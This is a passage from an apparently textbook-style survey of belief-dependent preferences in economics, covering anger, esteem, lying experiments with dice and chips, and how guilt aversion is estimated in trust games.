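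### Anger at a low offer

People who reject a low offer may be angry because they had hoped for more, whatever the proposer intended. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Alec Smith published a model of this in 2019, based on the old psychological hypothesis that frustration leads to aggression. A player's frustration is

max(what she expected to get at the start − the most she can now expect to get, 0)

Frustration differs from disappointment because it depends on what a player can still do. If she has been unlucky but can still get everything she hoped for, she isn't frustrated and has no urge to lash out.

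In the simplest version of the model, an angry player's utility is her own money minus θ times her frustration times what the other player gets. Suppose a responder in the mini-ultimatum game was certain of an even split but receives the greedy offer. She expected 5 and can now get at most 1, so her frustration is 4. Rejecting the offer costs her 1 and takes 9 from the proposer, so she rejects it if θ · 4 · 9 is above 1, which means θ is above about 0.03. If she had been certain of a greedy offer and had planned to accept it, she would have expected only 1, so she would feel no frustration and would take the money.

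Her own plan can also matter. If she thought the two offers equally likely and planned to accept either, she expected 3, and her frustration at the greedy offer is 2. If she planned to reject the greedy offer, she expected 2.5, and her frustration is 1.5. For a θ between about 0.06 and 0.07, she would be angry enough to reject the greedy offer if she had planned to accept it, but calm enough to accept it if she had planned to reject it, so no definite plan is rational.

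The model also has to specify whom a frustrated player blames, and Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith offer three versions. In their example, Penny is frustrated and can attack one of three people. If she blames everybody regardless of what they did, she attacks Don, who had no choice to make but is the easiest to hurt. If she blames people for what they could have prevented, she attacks Ben, who could have prevented her loss but had no way of knowing it. If she blames people for their intentions, she attacks Abe, the only one who could have meant to cause her loss.

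Anger and reciprocity can both explain why responders reject low offers and why proposers, foreseeing this, make fair ones. But they depend on different beliefs. An angry responder reacts to the gap between the offer and what she expected, while a reciprocal responder reacts to what she thinks the proposer meant to give her. The reciprocal responder may therefore reject a greedy offer even if she expected it.

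The models differ most clearly in what the proposer does. Under reciprocity, he may be hostile from the start and make a greedy offer that he expects the responder to reject. Under the 2019 model of anger he never would, because nobody can be frustrated before the game begins, so he makes whichever offer he thinks will earn him more.

Dhaene and Bouckaert's results from Leuven bear on this, although they did not design the experiment to test it. Given their beliefs, 32 of the 88 first movers should have expected to earn more from an even split, in most cases because they feared rejection. Twelve of them tried to keep €7 anyway. Reciprocity can explain this as unkindness towards people they expected to be unkind, while anger can't explain it. But the 12 may have liked a gamble, or misunderstood the questions about beliefs, as Dhaene and Bouckaert think some participants did. Neither theory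 explains why 19 first movers offered an even split when keeping more would have raised their expected earnings and let them retaliate.

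## Esteem: caring what others think of you

Guilt, reciprocity and anger all concern how one person treats another, but esteem can matter even when nobody else stands to gain or lose. Someone who cares about esteem gets utility from what an observer believes about her actions or character at the end of the game, even if the observer will never act on that belief.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg give a simple formula for the esteem that comes from beliefs about deeds:

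own payoff + θ · (observer's probability that she did good − his probability that she did bad)

Suppose a cashier finds 10 more in the till than the receipts show, and can hand it in or pocket it. If a camera will show her boss what she did, pocketing the money makes him certain that she did bad instead of certain that she did good. This lowers her esteem payoff by 2θ, so she hands the money in if θ is above 5. Without a camera, a till with no surplus looks normal, and the boss may think there is only a 10% chance that she took something. Pocketing the money then lowers her esteem payoff by 1.1θ, so she hands it in only if θ is above about 9.

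Simple guilt would not stop her in either case, because the boss did not expect a surplus and so isn't disappointed to get none. Esteem, like guilt from blame, depends on what he concludes afterwards rather than on what he expected.

A cashier may want her boss to think well of her because it will get her promoted. An ordinary game can describe that, since his opinion is only a means to money. But she may still care what he thinks of her on her last day, even if she will never need a reference. Her opinion of herself is a separate matter, because she knows what she did even if he doesn't.

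### What a gift reveals

People who want others to think well of their character are judged by their deeds, and what observers infer from a deed depends on who else does it. Suppose that giving 10 to charity brings generous people 12 units of satisfaction and stingy people 2, and that half the population is generous. In private, only the generous give. In public, everyone also gets utility equal to the observers' average estimate of the satisfaction he or she gets from giving.

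If only generous people gave in public, a gift would raise observers' estimate of the giver's satisfaction from 2 to 12. A stingy person who gave would then gain 10 in esteem and 2 in satisfaction, which together are worth more than the money, so stingy people would give too. But if everyone gave, observers would learn nothing from a gift and would put a giver's satisfaction at the average of 7. Even if they assumed that anyone who refused was stingy, a stingy person would gain only 5 in esteem by giving. With her 2 in satisfaction, that is worth less than the money, so she would keep it.

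In equilibrium, a quarter of the stingy people give. Four in five givers are then generous, so observers estimate a giver's satisfaction at 10. A stingy person who gives gains 8 in esteem and 2 in satisfaction, which together equal the cost of the gift. Generous people would give anyway, but they get less esteem for it than if no stingy people gave.

Models of this kind can explain why people seldom give to charity anonymously but are happy to give under their own names, a pattern Amihai Glazer and Kai Konrad documented in 1996. Caring about esteem can also stop people from asking for a service they need. In a model by Claudia Hupkau and François Maniquet, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe, capable people may not ask because they don't want to be mistaken for less capable people who do.

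### Why everyone wears the same colour

Bernheim's 1994 model of conformity concerns beliefs about character, or more exactly about taste. In the special case that Battigalli and Dufwenberg present, people differ in how bright they like their clothes. A person's taste t is somewhere between 0 and 2, with every value equally common, and she chooses a colour c from the same range. Others see the colour but not the taste. The fashionable taste is 1, and her utility is

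−(t − c)² − (1 − others' estimate of t)²

The first part is her discomfort at wearing a colour she doesn't like, and the second is the status she loses if others think her taste is unfashionable.

Everyone wearing colour 1 can be an equilibrium. Since people of all tastes wear it, observers learn nothing from it and estimate each wearer's taste as the average, which is the fashionable 1, so nobody loses status. A woman with a taste of 0.4 is 0.6 away from the colour she likes, so her utility is −0.36. Suppose observers would assume that anyone in another colour had an extreme taste of 0 or 2. If she wore her favourite colour, she would lose a full unit of status, for a utility of −1. Even a person with a taste of 0 would do no better by switching to her favourite colour, because she would get −1 either way.

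The result depends on what people would think of a rebel, and since nobody rebels, experience never corrects those beliefs. If observers took colours at face value instead, the woman could wear 0.7. She would lose 0.09 in comfort and 0.09 in status, for a total of 0.18, which is half of what she loses by conforming, and people would start to abandon the uniform. Conformity is therefore easiest to sustain where people suspect that even a small departure is a sign of something more extreme.

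Now suppose that everyone will learn each person's taste whatever she wears. Her clothes can no longer affect her status, so she wears the colour she likes. But nobody in this example is better off. The woman with a taste of 0.4 no longer loses 0.36 in comfort, but she loses 0.36 in status because others know her taste. Ronen Gradwohl and Rann Smorodinsky found a similar trade-off in a model of privacy. When other people can see what someone does, she either distorts her behaviour to hide what she is like or suffers because they find out.

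### A die that only one person sees

Lying experiments test esteem more sharply, because experimenters can know how often honest people would make a given report. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and type in the result. Reporting a 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs (worth about 80 US cents each at the time), and reporting a 6 earned nothing. Only the first roll counted, but students could keep rolling to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing didn't reveal whether they had lied.

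The experimenters could not tell whether any individual had lied, but honest students would have made each report about 16.7% of the time. Among the 389 students who took part in the main version for the first time, 35% claimed the top payoff of 5, 27% claimed 4, and only 6.4% claimed a payoff of 0.

If nobody lies to earn less, everyone who claimed nothing was telling the truth. Honest people roll a 6, which paid nothing, one time in six, so at most 6 × 6.4%, or about 39%, of the students were honest regardless of what they rolled. By a similar calculation, at most 22% would always claim 5. The large number of 4s is harder to explain. Some students must have lied and still claimed a franc less than they could have, although a claim of 5 was just as safe.

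Greed and a fixed dislike of lying can't explain why anyone would falsely claim 4, since claiming 5 would also be a lie and pays more. A dislike that grows steeply with the size of the lie could explain it, but if everyone had the same dislike, they would all exaggerate by the same amount, such as two francs, and nobody would claim 0 or 1.

Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2018), in *Lies in disguise*, explain the pattern by esteem. Their reporter doesn't mind cheating, but she minds if an observer thinks she has cheated, in proportion to how much he thinks she took. If she reports a payoff of y, her utility is

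y − θ · (the average amount by which he thinks she exaggerated)

The observer sees her report but not her roll. He can be a neighbour, a tax inspector or the experimenter, and he does nothing but draw conclusions.

Full honesty cannot be an equilibrium, however large θ is. If everyone were honest, the observer would believe any report. Reporting 5 would then earn 5 without arousing suspicion, so everyone would report 5.

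If everyone claims 5, the observer learns nothing about the roll from a claim. He knows that the average roll is worth 2.5, so he thinks the reporter has exaggerated by 2.5 on average. Her utility is therefore 5 − 2.5θ. She can get a utility of 0 by claiming 0, because nobody can suspect her of inflating that claim. If θ is above 2, claiming 0 is better, so full lying isn't an equilibrium either.

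Some people must therefore lie and others not, and they must spread their lies out. The working paper by Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg constructs an equilibrium in which nobody lies downwards. With a θ of 3, it works as follows:

1. Anyone who rolled less than 5 claims 5 with a probability of 1/4.
2. Those who don't, and who rolled less than 4, claim 4 with a probability of 2/7.
3. The process continues downwards, with probabilities of 1/3 for claiming 3, 2/5 for claiming 2 and 1/2 for claiming 1.
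4. Anyone who has not lied by then reports her true roll.

Of every nine people who claim 5, four rolled it, and the other five rolled 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, one each. The five liars exaggerated by 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 in total, so an observer suspects each of the nine of exaggerating by 15/9 on average. Multiplied by a θ of 3, this suspicion lowers each person's utility by 5, which cancels the money she receives. A claim of 4 brings less suspicion and lowers utility by 4, and so on down to 0. Every report therefore gives the same utility, and nobody can do better by changing hers.

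The next table compares the equilibrium with the reports in Zurich.

| Payoff claimed | If all were honest | Equilibrium with θ = 3 | Students in Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 26.8% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Most strikingly, the model produces honest people, partial liars and full liars even though everyone has the same θ. Honest people also come under suspicion. A woman who truthfully reports a 5 gets no more utility than one who claims nothing, because the observer can't tell her from the liars.

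The equilibrium fits the high claims well but not the low ones. It predicts that about 7 of the 389 students would claim nothing, but 25 did. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg also chose the value of θ to suit the data and picked this equilibrium from several. If θ is at least 1, for instance, everyone might report 0 because the observer would assume any higher claim was completely made up. They consider the equilibrium in the table the most plausible, but the theory doesn't rule out the others.

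If the observer sees the roll as well as the report, he has nothing left to infer. For each unit she exaggerates, the reporter gains 1 in money and loses θ in esteem, so she is honest if θ is above 1 and claims 5 if θ is below 1. Partial lies disappear, because a smaller lie no longer makes her look more honest than she is.

### Tests with visible rolls and rare prizes

In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) found that more participants told partial lies when the experimenter couldn't see their outcomes than when the experimenter could. The esteem account predicts this difference, but the most common lie was still to claim the maximum.

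Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, found that people also lie less when someone can see the truth. In one condition, 155 people in Nottingham each drew a numbered chip from an envelope and reported a number from 1 to 10, which was their payment in pounds. In the other, a computer made the draw for 133 people and stored the result. Each of them took coins from an envelope and left without meeting the experimenter, who later counted the remaining coins at each desk. He could tell whether the person at a given desk had lied, but not who that person was. Reports were much lower in this condition, even though its anonymity should have encouraged lying.

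When the computer had stored the draws, about 40% of liars took less than the maximum. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model can't account for them, because when the observer knows the truth, a smaller lie loses as much esteem per pound gained as a larger one. Some other motive must also limit the size of lies.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also ran a version of their experiment without the die. They let 34 students choose a payment from 0 to 5 francs, so nobody had to lie to get the most. Four students took 4 francs and one took 1. A few people apparently dislike looking greedy, which may also explain some of the 4s reported in the main experiment.

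In another test, Abeler and colleagues varied how believable a lie was. Participants drew a chip worth £4 or £10, and either 10% or 60% of the chips were worth £10. Someone who drew £4 had the same temptation to tell the same lie in both cases, but a claim of £10 was much less suspicious when most people really drew it.

| Chips worth £10 | Participants | Expected to draw £4 | Reported £4 | Minimum share of £4 draws that became lies |
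|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 146 | 131 | 80 | 39% |
| 60% | 328 | 131 | 43 | 67% |

The last column assumes that nobody who drew £10 reported £4 and the draws matched their expected numbers. The difference is large, and a private dislike of lying cannot explain it, because such a dislike would depend only on what a person drew and what she reported.

People might also lie more because they think others do. Abeler and colleagues tested this by asking one group to imagine that a few participants had claimed £10, and another to imagine that most had, when only 10% of the chips were worth that much. On average, the first group then guessed that 41% of people in the real experiment had claimed £10, and the second guessed 62%. When they drew chips themselves, 55% of the first group and 49% of the second claimed £10. Imitation would produce the opposite difference, but this one isn't statistically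 significant, and the experiment was too small to detect an effect of less than about 15 percentage points.

### Being honest and seeming honest

Abeler and colleagues also combined 90 studies of this type, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the maximum payment was $1, they took home about 62 cents, compared with 50 cents if everyone had been honest. Raising the possible gain from a few cents to $50 made hardly any difference. The model of Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg is consistent with this, because multiplying every payment by the same number also multiplies the suspicion by that number, which leaves the equilibria unchanged.

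Together, these studies and the new experiments ruled out most of the explanations that Abeler and colleagues considered, including guilt aversion. A wish to seem honest could not explain the results by itself either. If people cared only about the chance that others thought they had lied, they would often all make the same report, which never happens in practice. The two remaining models combine a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest.

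A simple version of one of them gives a person's utility as

r − 3 (if she lied) − θ · (share of liars among people who report r)

where r is a payment from 1 to 6 and θ varies evenly across people from 0 to 12. In equilibrium about 37% of those who report 6 are lying, 15% of those who report 5, and nobody who reports less. Consider three people who all rolled a 1.

| θ | Utility from reporting 1 | From reporting 5 | From reporting 6 | What she reports |
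|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1 |

The person in the middle row lies, but stops at 5 because a 6 looks too suspicious. In this version, unlike in Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model, people behave differently because their sensitivities differ. It predicts that 7%, 13%, 17%, 17%, 20% and 27% of people will report payments of 1 to 6 respectively, which fits the combined studies well. But it also predicts that every liar will report the maximum when the observer can see the draw, and in Nottingham only about 60% of liars did.

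The models also differ in which of the observer's beliefs lowers her utility. In this one it is the probability he assigns to her having lied, while in the other it is the amount he thinks she took. Abeler and colleagues leave the choice between them to future research.

### An audience that isn't there

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with a concern for esteem. In one version of their experiment, 137 students each took their money from an envelope of coins, sealed the rest in a second envelope and dropped it anonymously into a box. Another 140 left their sealed envelopes on their desks, so that the experimenter could match them to names. If students had cared only about the experimenter's opinion, all those who used the box should have taken 5 francs. But 33% did, compared with 29% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

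Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg reply that other experiments have found effects of anonymity. In one, by Julian Conrads and Sebastian Lotz, people reported the results of four coin flips, and more of them claimed the highest possible score when they were more anonymous. The other reply is that people may have absorbed the concern so thoroughly that they care what an observer would have concluded even when no one is watching. Parents who want honest children might well raise them this way. But if people respond to an imagined observer, removing the real audience doesn't test the theory. An experimenter has to vary what an audience could infer, as Abeler and colleagues did with the chips.

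The equilibrium also requires observers to be shrewd. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi paid 60 other students to guess what people had reported. The 41 who had never taken part guessed on average that 28% had claimed 5 and 17% had claimed 4. They suspected the 5s but not the 4s, so claiming 4 was a good disguise. The 19 who had taken part before guessed 48% and 23%. People also claimed 5 more often when they rolled the die a second time (52%, up from 32% the first time). The equilibrium may therefore describe experienced observers better than inexperienced ones, although the reports it fits came from newcomers.

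### Paying to leave and hiding behind chance

If people are generous because of what others will think, some should be willing to pay to avoid the situation. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes tested this in 2006 with a $10 dictator game. After deciding how much to give, but before the recipient had heard about the game, dictators learned that they could leave with $9. The recipient would then get nothing and never find out about the game.

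About a third of the dictators paid to leave. Neither selfishness nor altruism can explain this, because they could have stayed and kept all $10, or kept $9 and given the recipient $1. In another version, the recipient would never learn about the game or where any money came from, and almost nobody left.

Esteem explains both results, but so does simple guilt. A recipient who hasn't heard of the game expects nothing. Suppose a dictator thinks that a recipient who knows about the game expects $3. Staying and keeping everything gives her 10 − 3θ, so if θ is above one-third, she prefers to leave with $9. Dana, Cain and Dawes themselves thought that people gave to avoid violating expectations.

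James Andreoni and Bernheim separated the two motives more clearly in 2009 by giving dictators an alibi. Each divided $20 with another person, but chance sometimes overruled the dictator and gave the recipient nothing. Recipients saw what they got and knew how likely chance was to intervene, but not whether it had. Suppose half of all dictators would give nothing. If chance never intervenes, a recipient who gets nothing knows that the dictator chose it. If chance intervenes three times in four, the probability that the dictator chose it is only

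(1/4 × 1/2) / (3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2) = 1/7

When chance was more likely to override their choice, fewer dictators split the money evenly and more gave nothing. Reduced guilt could partly explain this, since recipients had less reason to expect anything. But in another version, the chance outcome gave the recipient $1 instead of nothing, and many dictators gave exactly $1. Reduced guilt alone would give them no particular reason to choose that amount, but they would have one if they wanted their gift to look like the result of chance.

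### What pride and shame are worth

These experiments show that people will pay to avoid being thought badly of, but they don't measure how much people value being thought well of. Luigi Butera, Robert Metcalfe, William Morrison and Dmitry Taubinsky measured both in a 2022 study. They asked members of a YMCA gym how much they would pay to have their attendance made public, or to keep it private, for each number of visits they might make. They also ran experiments on charity work. In both settings, publicity made people do more. People who did a lot would pay to have it made public, while those who did little would pay to keep it private.

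Economists who count only the extra visits or donations would miss these gains and losses. Publicity cannot raise everyone's standing at once if observers judge correctly. In the earlier charity example, observers who know nothing about two people, one generous and one stingy, rate each at 7. Once they learn the truth, the generous person's rating rises by 5 and the stingy person's falls by 5. If pride and shame count equally, the two changes cancel. If a unit of shame hurts one and a half times as much as a unit of pride pleases, the pair lose 2.5 overall. Publicity is then worthwhile only if the good behaviour it causes is worth more than this loss.

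## Telling the motives apart and measuring their strength

A trustee who shares gives up 4 so that the truster can have 10. She may want to avoid guilt, repay his kindness or make him think well of her. She may also be altruistic, or she may dislike having more than other people. Any of these motives, if strong enough, would lead her to share, so nobody can identify her motive from the act alone.

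### What choices and money leave out

An economist who watched one trustee play the trust game a hundred times, each time with a new truster, could mistake her guilt for altruism if he recorded only the moves and payoffs. Suppose she feels simple guilt with a θ of 0.6, and trusters in her town put the chance of sharing at 0.9. Grabbing would gain her 4, but guilt would lower her utility by 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, so she shares every time. Knowing neither her θ nor the trusters' beliefs, the economist would conclude that she is an altruist who values each unit the truster gets at least 0.4 times as much as one of her own, since an altruist would need at least that weight to give up 4 so that the truster gets 10.

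The economist's theory fits all hundred observations, and a thousand more of the same kind would not reveal its error. Then news of some swindles lowers trusters' estimates to 0.6. This is still above one half, so they continue to trust her, but her guilt from grabbing falls to 3.6. She now grabs every time, although the economist predicted that she would keep sharing.

Even if we knew that guilt was her motive, we could not tell from her choice how strong it was. Sharing shows only that θ times q is above 0.4, and a θ of 0.5 with a q of 0.9 gives the same product, 0.45, as a θ of 4.5 with a q of 0.1. In *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, Salonia describes a similar difficulty for people whose own beliefs affect their well-being, such as patients who avoid a medical test. Salonia solves it by inferring beliefs and preferences together from choices between menus, which are sets of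 options that a person will choose from later. The dictators who paid to leave with $9 made roughly this kind of choice, and it revealed more about their motives than a gift would have.

Most experimenters instead change one feature of the game and see who reacts. The table shows how four such changes affect a trustee's willingness to share. Each row assumes that everything else stays the same, including her second-order belief unless the row mentions it. The reciprocity column follows Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model.

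| Change | Simple guilt | Reciprocity | Esteem | Altruism | Dislike of inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truster expected more | More | Less | Same | Same | Same |
| He will now learn what she chose | Same | Same | More | Same | Same |
| A random device made his move for him | Same | Less | Same | Same | Same |
| His payoffs double and hers do not | More | More | Same | More | Less |

Telling all five motives apart therefore requires data on beliefs, on who can see what, on the stakes and on who made the earlier move. No experiment has varied all four, and changing one often changes another. For instance, people who learn that the stakes have doubled may also revise their beliefs about what others will do.

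### Putting a price on guilt

If each unit of money adds one unit of utility, θ is the amount a person would pay to avoid leaving someone one unit of money short of what he expected. Bellemare and colleagues estimated this amount in their study of the Dutch population, using a four-player game. Player A either accepted a fixed division of money or let player B choose between two others. Players C and D made no choices but also received money. The payoffs varied across games and averaged between €20 and €25 per player.

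The analysis used 1,078 B players who chose and then guessed what A had expected, and another 540 who saw A's actual expectation before choosing. The table gives each estimate of how much B players would pay to avoid letting A down by €1. The last column allows for the possibility that guilt-prone people also think others expect more of them.

| B players | Ignoring the link between guilt and beliefs | Allowing for it |
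|---|---|---|
| Guessed what A expected | €1.43 | €0.39 |
| Saw what A expected | €0.56 | €0.79 |

The estimate of €1.43 is hard to believe because it implies that the average person, like a Tipper with a θ above 1, would hand over whatever others expected. Allowing for the link shrinks the difference between the two groups enough that what remains could be due to chance. A third approach, which assumed that beliefs were correct instead of using the guesses, gave €0.66. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that people would pay between €0.40 and €0.80 on average.

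That range covers very different behavior in the trust game. A trustee with a θ of 0.4 never strictly prefers to share, while one with a θ of 0.8 shares with anyone who thinks sharing is more likely than not.

Some of the measured guilt may also be altruism. In the statistical model, B cares about money and guilt but not about A's payoff as such. Guilt in this game equals the probability A assigned to the kinder choice, multiplied by how much more A gets from it. An altruist also responds to how much more A gets, so altruism can be counted as guilt, the reverse of the economist's error. The inactive players, C and D, provide a partial check. An altruist who cared about everybody equally would have been willing to pay to benefit them, and B players showed no such willingness. However, B players may have felt more generous towards A, who had let them decide.

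Charles Bellemare and Alexander Sebald have tried to do without data on beliefs. Choices alone can put limits on θ, though not always useful ones, as the trust game shows. If guilt is a trustee's only reason to share, and she shares, her θ must be at least 0.4 whatever she believes, because q can't be above 1. If she grabs, her θ could be anything, since she may have thought that he expected nothing.

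*Learning about a Class of Belief-Dependent Preferences without Information on Beliefs* (Bellemare and Sebald, 2011) analysed Dutch data and found that some groups would pay at least €0.16 to avoid letting another player down by €1, while reciprocity had no significant effect. *Measuring Belief-Dependent Preferences without Information about Beliefs* (Bellemare and Sebald, 2019) found significant reciprocity in Denmark, and participants' answers to a questionnaire supported this. The same general approach produced evidence for a different motive in each country, so any one estimate may not hold for people in general.

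An experimenter who knows what the truster expects can set tighter limits on the trustee's guilt sensitivity, θ. *Functional Connectivity Basis and Underlying Cognitive Mechanisms for Gender Differences*, a brain-imaging study, gives an example in which the trustee can keep 910 and leave the truster 220, or cooperate, which gives her 650 and him 780. The truster thinks there is an 80% chance she will cooperate, so defecting would disappoint him by 0.8 × (780 − 220) = 448. Her θ is at least 260/448 ≈ 0.58 if she gives up 260 to avoid disappointing him, and at most 0.58 if she defects. Repeating this with other payoffs narrows the range. But cooperating also reduces the gap between the two players' payoffs from 690 to 130, so a trustee who dislikes inequality might make the same choice.

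*Gender differences in guilt aversion in Korea and the United Kingdom* (Nihonsugi, Tanaka and Haruno, 2022) used a trust game to measure guilt aversion in 294 people in Korea and 347 in Britain, and found it stronger in men than in women in both samples. An earlier study had found the same difference in Japan, but the Dutch estimates did not vary significantly with gender, age, education or income. The Japanese study suggested that men were more sensitive to social norms. If so, part of what these games measure as guilt may be a wish to follow a rule.

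### Looking for both kinds of people

Engler, Kerschbamer and Page (2016), in *Guilt-Averse or Reciprocal?*, tested whether earlier trust games had weak results because the opposite reactions of guilt-averse and reciprocal trustees cancelled out. The truster could keep all $10 he had or send $3, which grew to $15. Chance then either ended the game or let the trustee return as much of the $15 as she liked. Each of 70 trustees chose how much to return in three versions of the game, with a 50%, 70% or 90% chance of continuing.

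A truster who is more likely to get something back should expect more. Forty observers with no stake in the game guessed how much trustees would return if they could. Based on these guesses, multiplied by the chance that the game continued, a truster could expect $1.86, $2.78 and $3.67 in the three versions. Yet trustees returned almost the same amount in each version, on average $3.30, $3.60 and $3.60.

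Engler and colleagues set aside 19 trustees who returned nothing or almost nothing, and used a statistical model to sort the rest. They estimated that 46% were guilt-averse, 27% were reciprocal and 29% were altruists whose returns did not depend on the version. But the responses were small. As the chance of continuing rose from 50% to 90%, guilt-averse trustees returned about 28 cents more and reciprocal trustees about 96 cents less. A separate test found no significant variation between people in how they responded. Engler and colleagues conclude that a mixture of types probably doesn't explain the earlier results.

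The experiment tests guilt less directly than it seems to, as an appendix to the paper explains. Suppose the chance of continuing is 90% and the truster thinks the trustee will return $10 if she can. On average he expects only $9 back. When she chooses, she knows that the game has continued, so returning $9 is enough to avoid disappointing him. If he foresees this, he expects 90% of $9, or $8.10, and she needs to return only that much. The sum shrinks at every step, so if both players reason this way and know that the other does, she returns nothing.

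Engler and colleagues find this prediction counterintuitive, and mention the alternative that she feels guilty for returning less than he expected her to return if given the chance. Their data fit that idea better. Before being multiplied by the chance of continuing, the observers' guesses were about $3.72, $3.97 and $4.08, a rise of only 36 cents from the first version to the last. A guilt-averse trustee would then have had little reason to change what she returned, and the 28-cent rise in the amount returned is about what one would expect. The sample is too small to establish this, but the flat averages are not strong evidence against guilt in this sense.

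### A questionnaire about paying back

Attanasi and colleagues looked for both motives within each person. In their trust game, each player gets €1 if the truster stays out. If he trusts, the trustee can share, which gives each of them €2, or take all €4. They asked 160 trustees to imagine that they had taken the €4 and to say how much they would pay back, given how likely the truster had thought they were to share. The trustees answered for eleven likelihoods, from no chance to certainty, and were not paid for their answers.

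Guilt makes the amount rise with the truster's expectation, and reciprocity makes it fall. Someone with both motives may pay back less at first and then more. In the model, a trustee shares if

G · q² + R · (3 − 2q) > 0.51

where G is her sensitivity to guilt, R is her sensitivity to reciprocity, and q is the probability of sharing that she thinks the truster had in mind. The guilt term is squared, so large disappointments count for more than in the simple formula. With a G of 0.6 and an R of 0.18, the left side is 0.54 when q is 0, about 0.49 when q is 0.3, and 0.78 when q is 1. She therefore shares with a truster who expected nothing, because his trust was generous, and with one who was certain, because she would let him down badly. If he thought the chance was 30%, neither motive is strong enough and she takes the money.

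| As the truster's expectation rises, the trustee would pay back | Attanasi and colleagues' interpretation | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| More | Guilt prevails | 88 |
| Less | Reciprocity prevails | 26 |
| Less at first, then more | Guilt prevails at high expectations | 8 |
| The same positive amount | The motives balance | 14 |
| Nothing | Selfish | 24 |

The answers of 138 trustees matched one of these patterns, and the researchers assigned the other 22 to the closest one. By this classification, guilt was the main motive for 55% of trustees and reciprocity for 16%. However, a constant positive amount also fits someone who dislikes inequality. The trustees were also giving hypothetical answers to a list of expectations, and such a list may encourage people to vary their answers.

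The answers helped predict what people did with real money. When trusters had not seen the questionnaire, 44% of the trustees who were clearly predicted to share did so, compared with 14% of those predicted to take the money. Attanasi and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that expectations don't matter. If so, differences among a person's eleven answers would be noise, and her average answer should predict her behaviour. Without disclosure, the correlation between average answers and sharing was only 0.09. The way people's answers varied with expectations was therefore a better guide to their behaviour than their overall generosity in the questionnaire.

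The 44% is also relevant to forward induction. A truster who cares only about money will trust only if he thinks the chance of sharing is at least one half. Yet among trustees who expected the truster to trust, only 43% thought he put the chance that high. Within that group, those the model predicted would share did so 88% of the time. Most of the failed predictions seem to have come from trustees who did not draw this inference, perhaps because they thought trusters had other reasons to trust.

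In 80 of the pairs, the truster saw the trustee's answers before the two played. Trustees knew that a truster would see their answers, but not that they would then play with that person, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of trustees in the other groups. The next table shows the effect of disclosure, in percentage points, when the trustee's answers showed enough guilt for the model to predict trust and sharing.

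| | Compared with pairs without disclosure | Compared with the same people earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Trusters who trusted | +59 | +40 |
| Truster's estimate of the chance of sharing | +26 | +23 |
| Trustee's guess at that estimate | +21 | +20 |
| Trustees who shared | +23 | +17 |

All the changes are statistically significant except those in the last row (p = 0.089 and 0.151). Trusters clearly used the information. Trustees realised that trusters now expected more. They probably shared more as a result, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the trustee was selfish, reciprocal or not guilt-averse enough, disclosure had no significant effect on either player.

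Something other than guilt may explain the extra sharing. A trustee who has told a truster, even through a questionnaire, that she would return a large part of the money may feel bound by what she said, much as she would by a promise.

### Whether lower expectations can rescue guilt

In Stringhi's experiment, doubling the truster's payoffs cut sharing by more than half. Altruism, reciprocity and guilt all predict a rise, because sharing now gives the truster twice as much at the same cost to the trustee.

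Trustees' guesses at the truster's estimate also fell, but by too little for guilt aversion to explain the drop in sharing. Sharing now gave the truster €16 instead of €8, so the guesses would have had to fall by more than half to make a guilt-averse trustee less willing to share. On average, trustees thought the truster expected about €2.80 before the doubling and €3.20 after it.

The averages combine eight rounds, in which players met a new partner each time and could learn from earlier rounds. The appendix to the version published by Stringhi (2026) gives the figures for each round. The first round, when players had no experience and beliefs had hardly fallen, gives the strongest evidence against guilt as the motive.

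| First round | Original payoffs | Truster's payoffs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee's guess at the truster's estimate of sharing | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Money she thought he expected | €2.97 | €4.68 |
| Trustees who shared | 44% | 16% |

In the first round, when payoffs were doubled, trustees thought that trusters expected over 50% more money, but the trustees shared about a third as often. Guilt can't explain this difference, unless the trustees who were most prone to guilt happened to think that trusters expected unusually little. In rounds four to six, trustees thought that trusters expected slightly less with doubled payoffs than without, so guilt could explain a small part of the difference in sharing in those rounds.

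Another result supports the same conclusion. Trustees whose previous partner had trusted them thought their next partner expected more, but they were not detectably more likely to share. Second-order beliefs and sharing still had a correlation of 0.45 across all rounds, which alone would have seemed to support guilt aversion.

Stringhi also sorted the 64 trustees by their patterns of choice. One behaved as if guilt-averse and nine as if averse to inequality, while 25 always took the money and seven always shared. Guilt may be more common in other settings. Doubling the truster's payoffs made him the richer player even if the trustee shared, and people may feel little guilt about disappointing someone better off.

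### The same choice for different reasons

Brain imaging offers evidence that doesn't depend on choices or stated beliefs. Chang, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Triangulating the Neural, Psychological, and Economic Bases of Guilt Aversion*, scanned people while they decided whether to honour a partner's trust. Several areas, including the insula and the temporal parietal junction, were more active when participants behaved as a model of guilt predicts. When they abused trust, activity rose in other areas, including the nucleus accumbens, which neuroscientists associate with reward.

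These findings fit the idea that people weigh guilt against gain, but in an ordinary trust game the scans could equally reflect a dislike of inequality.

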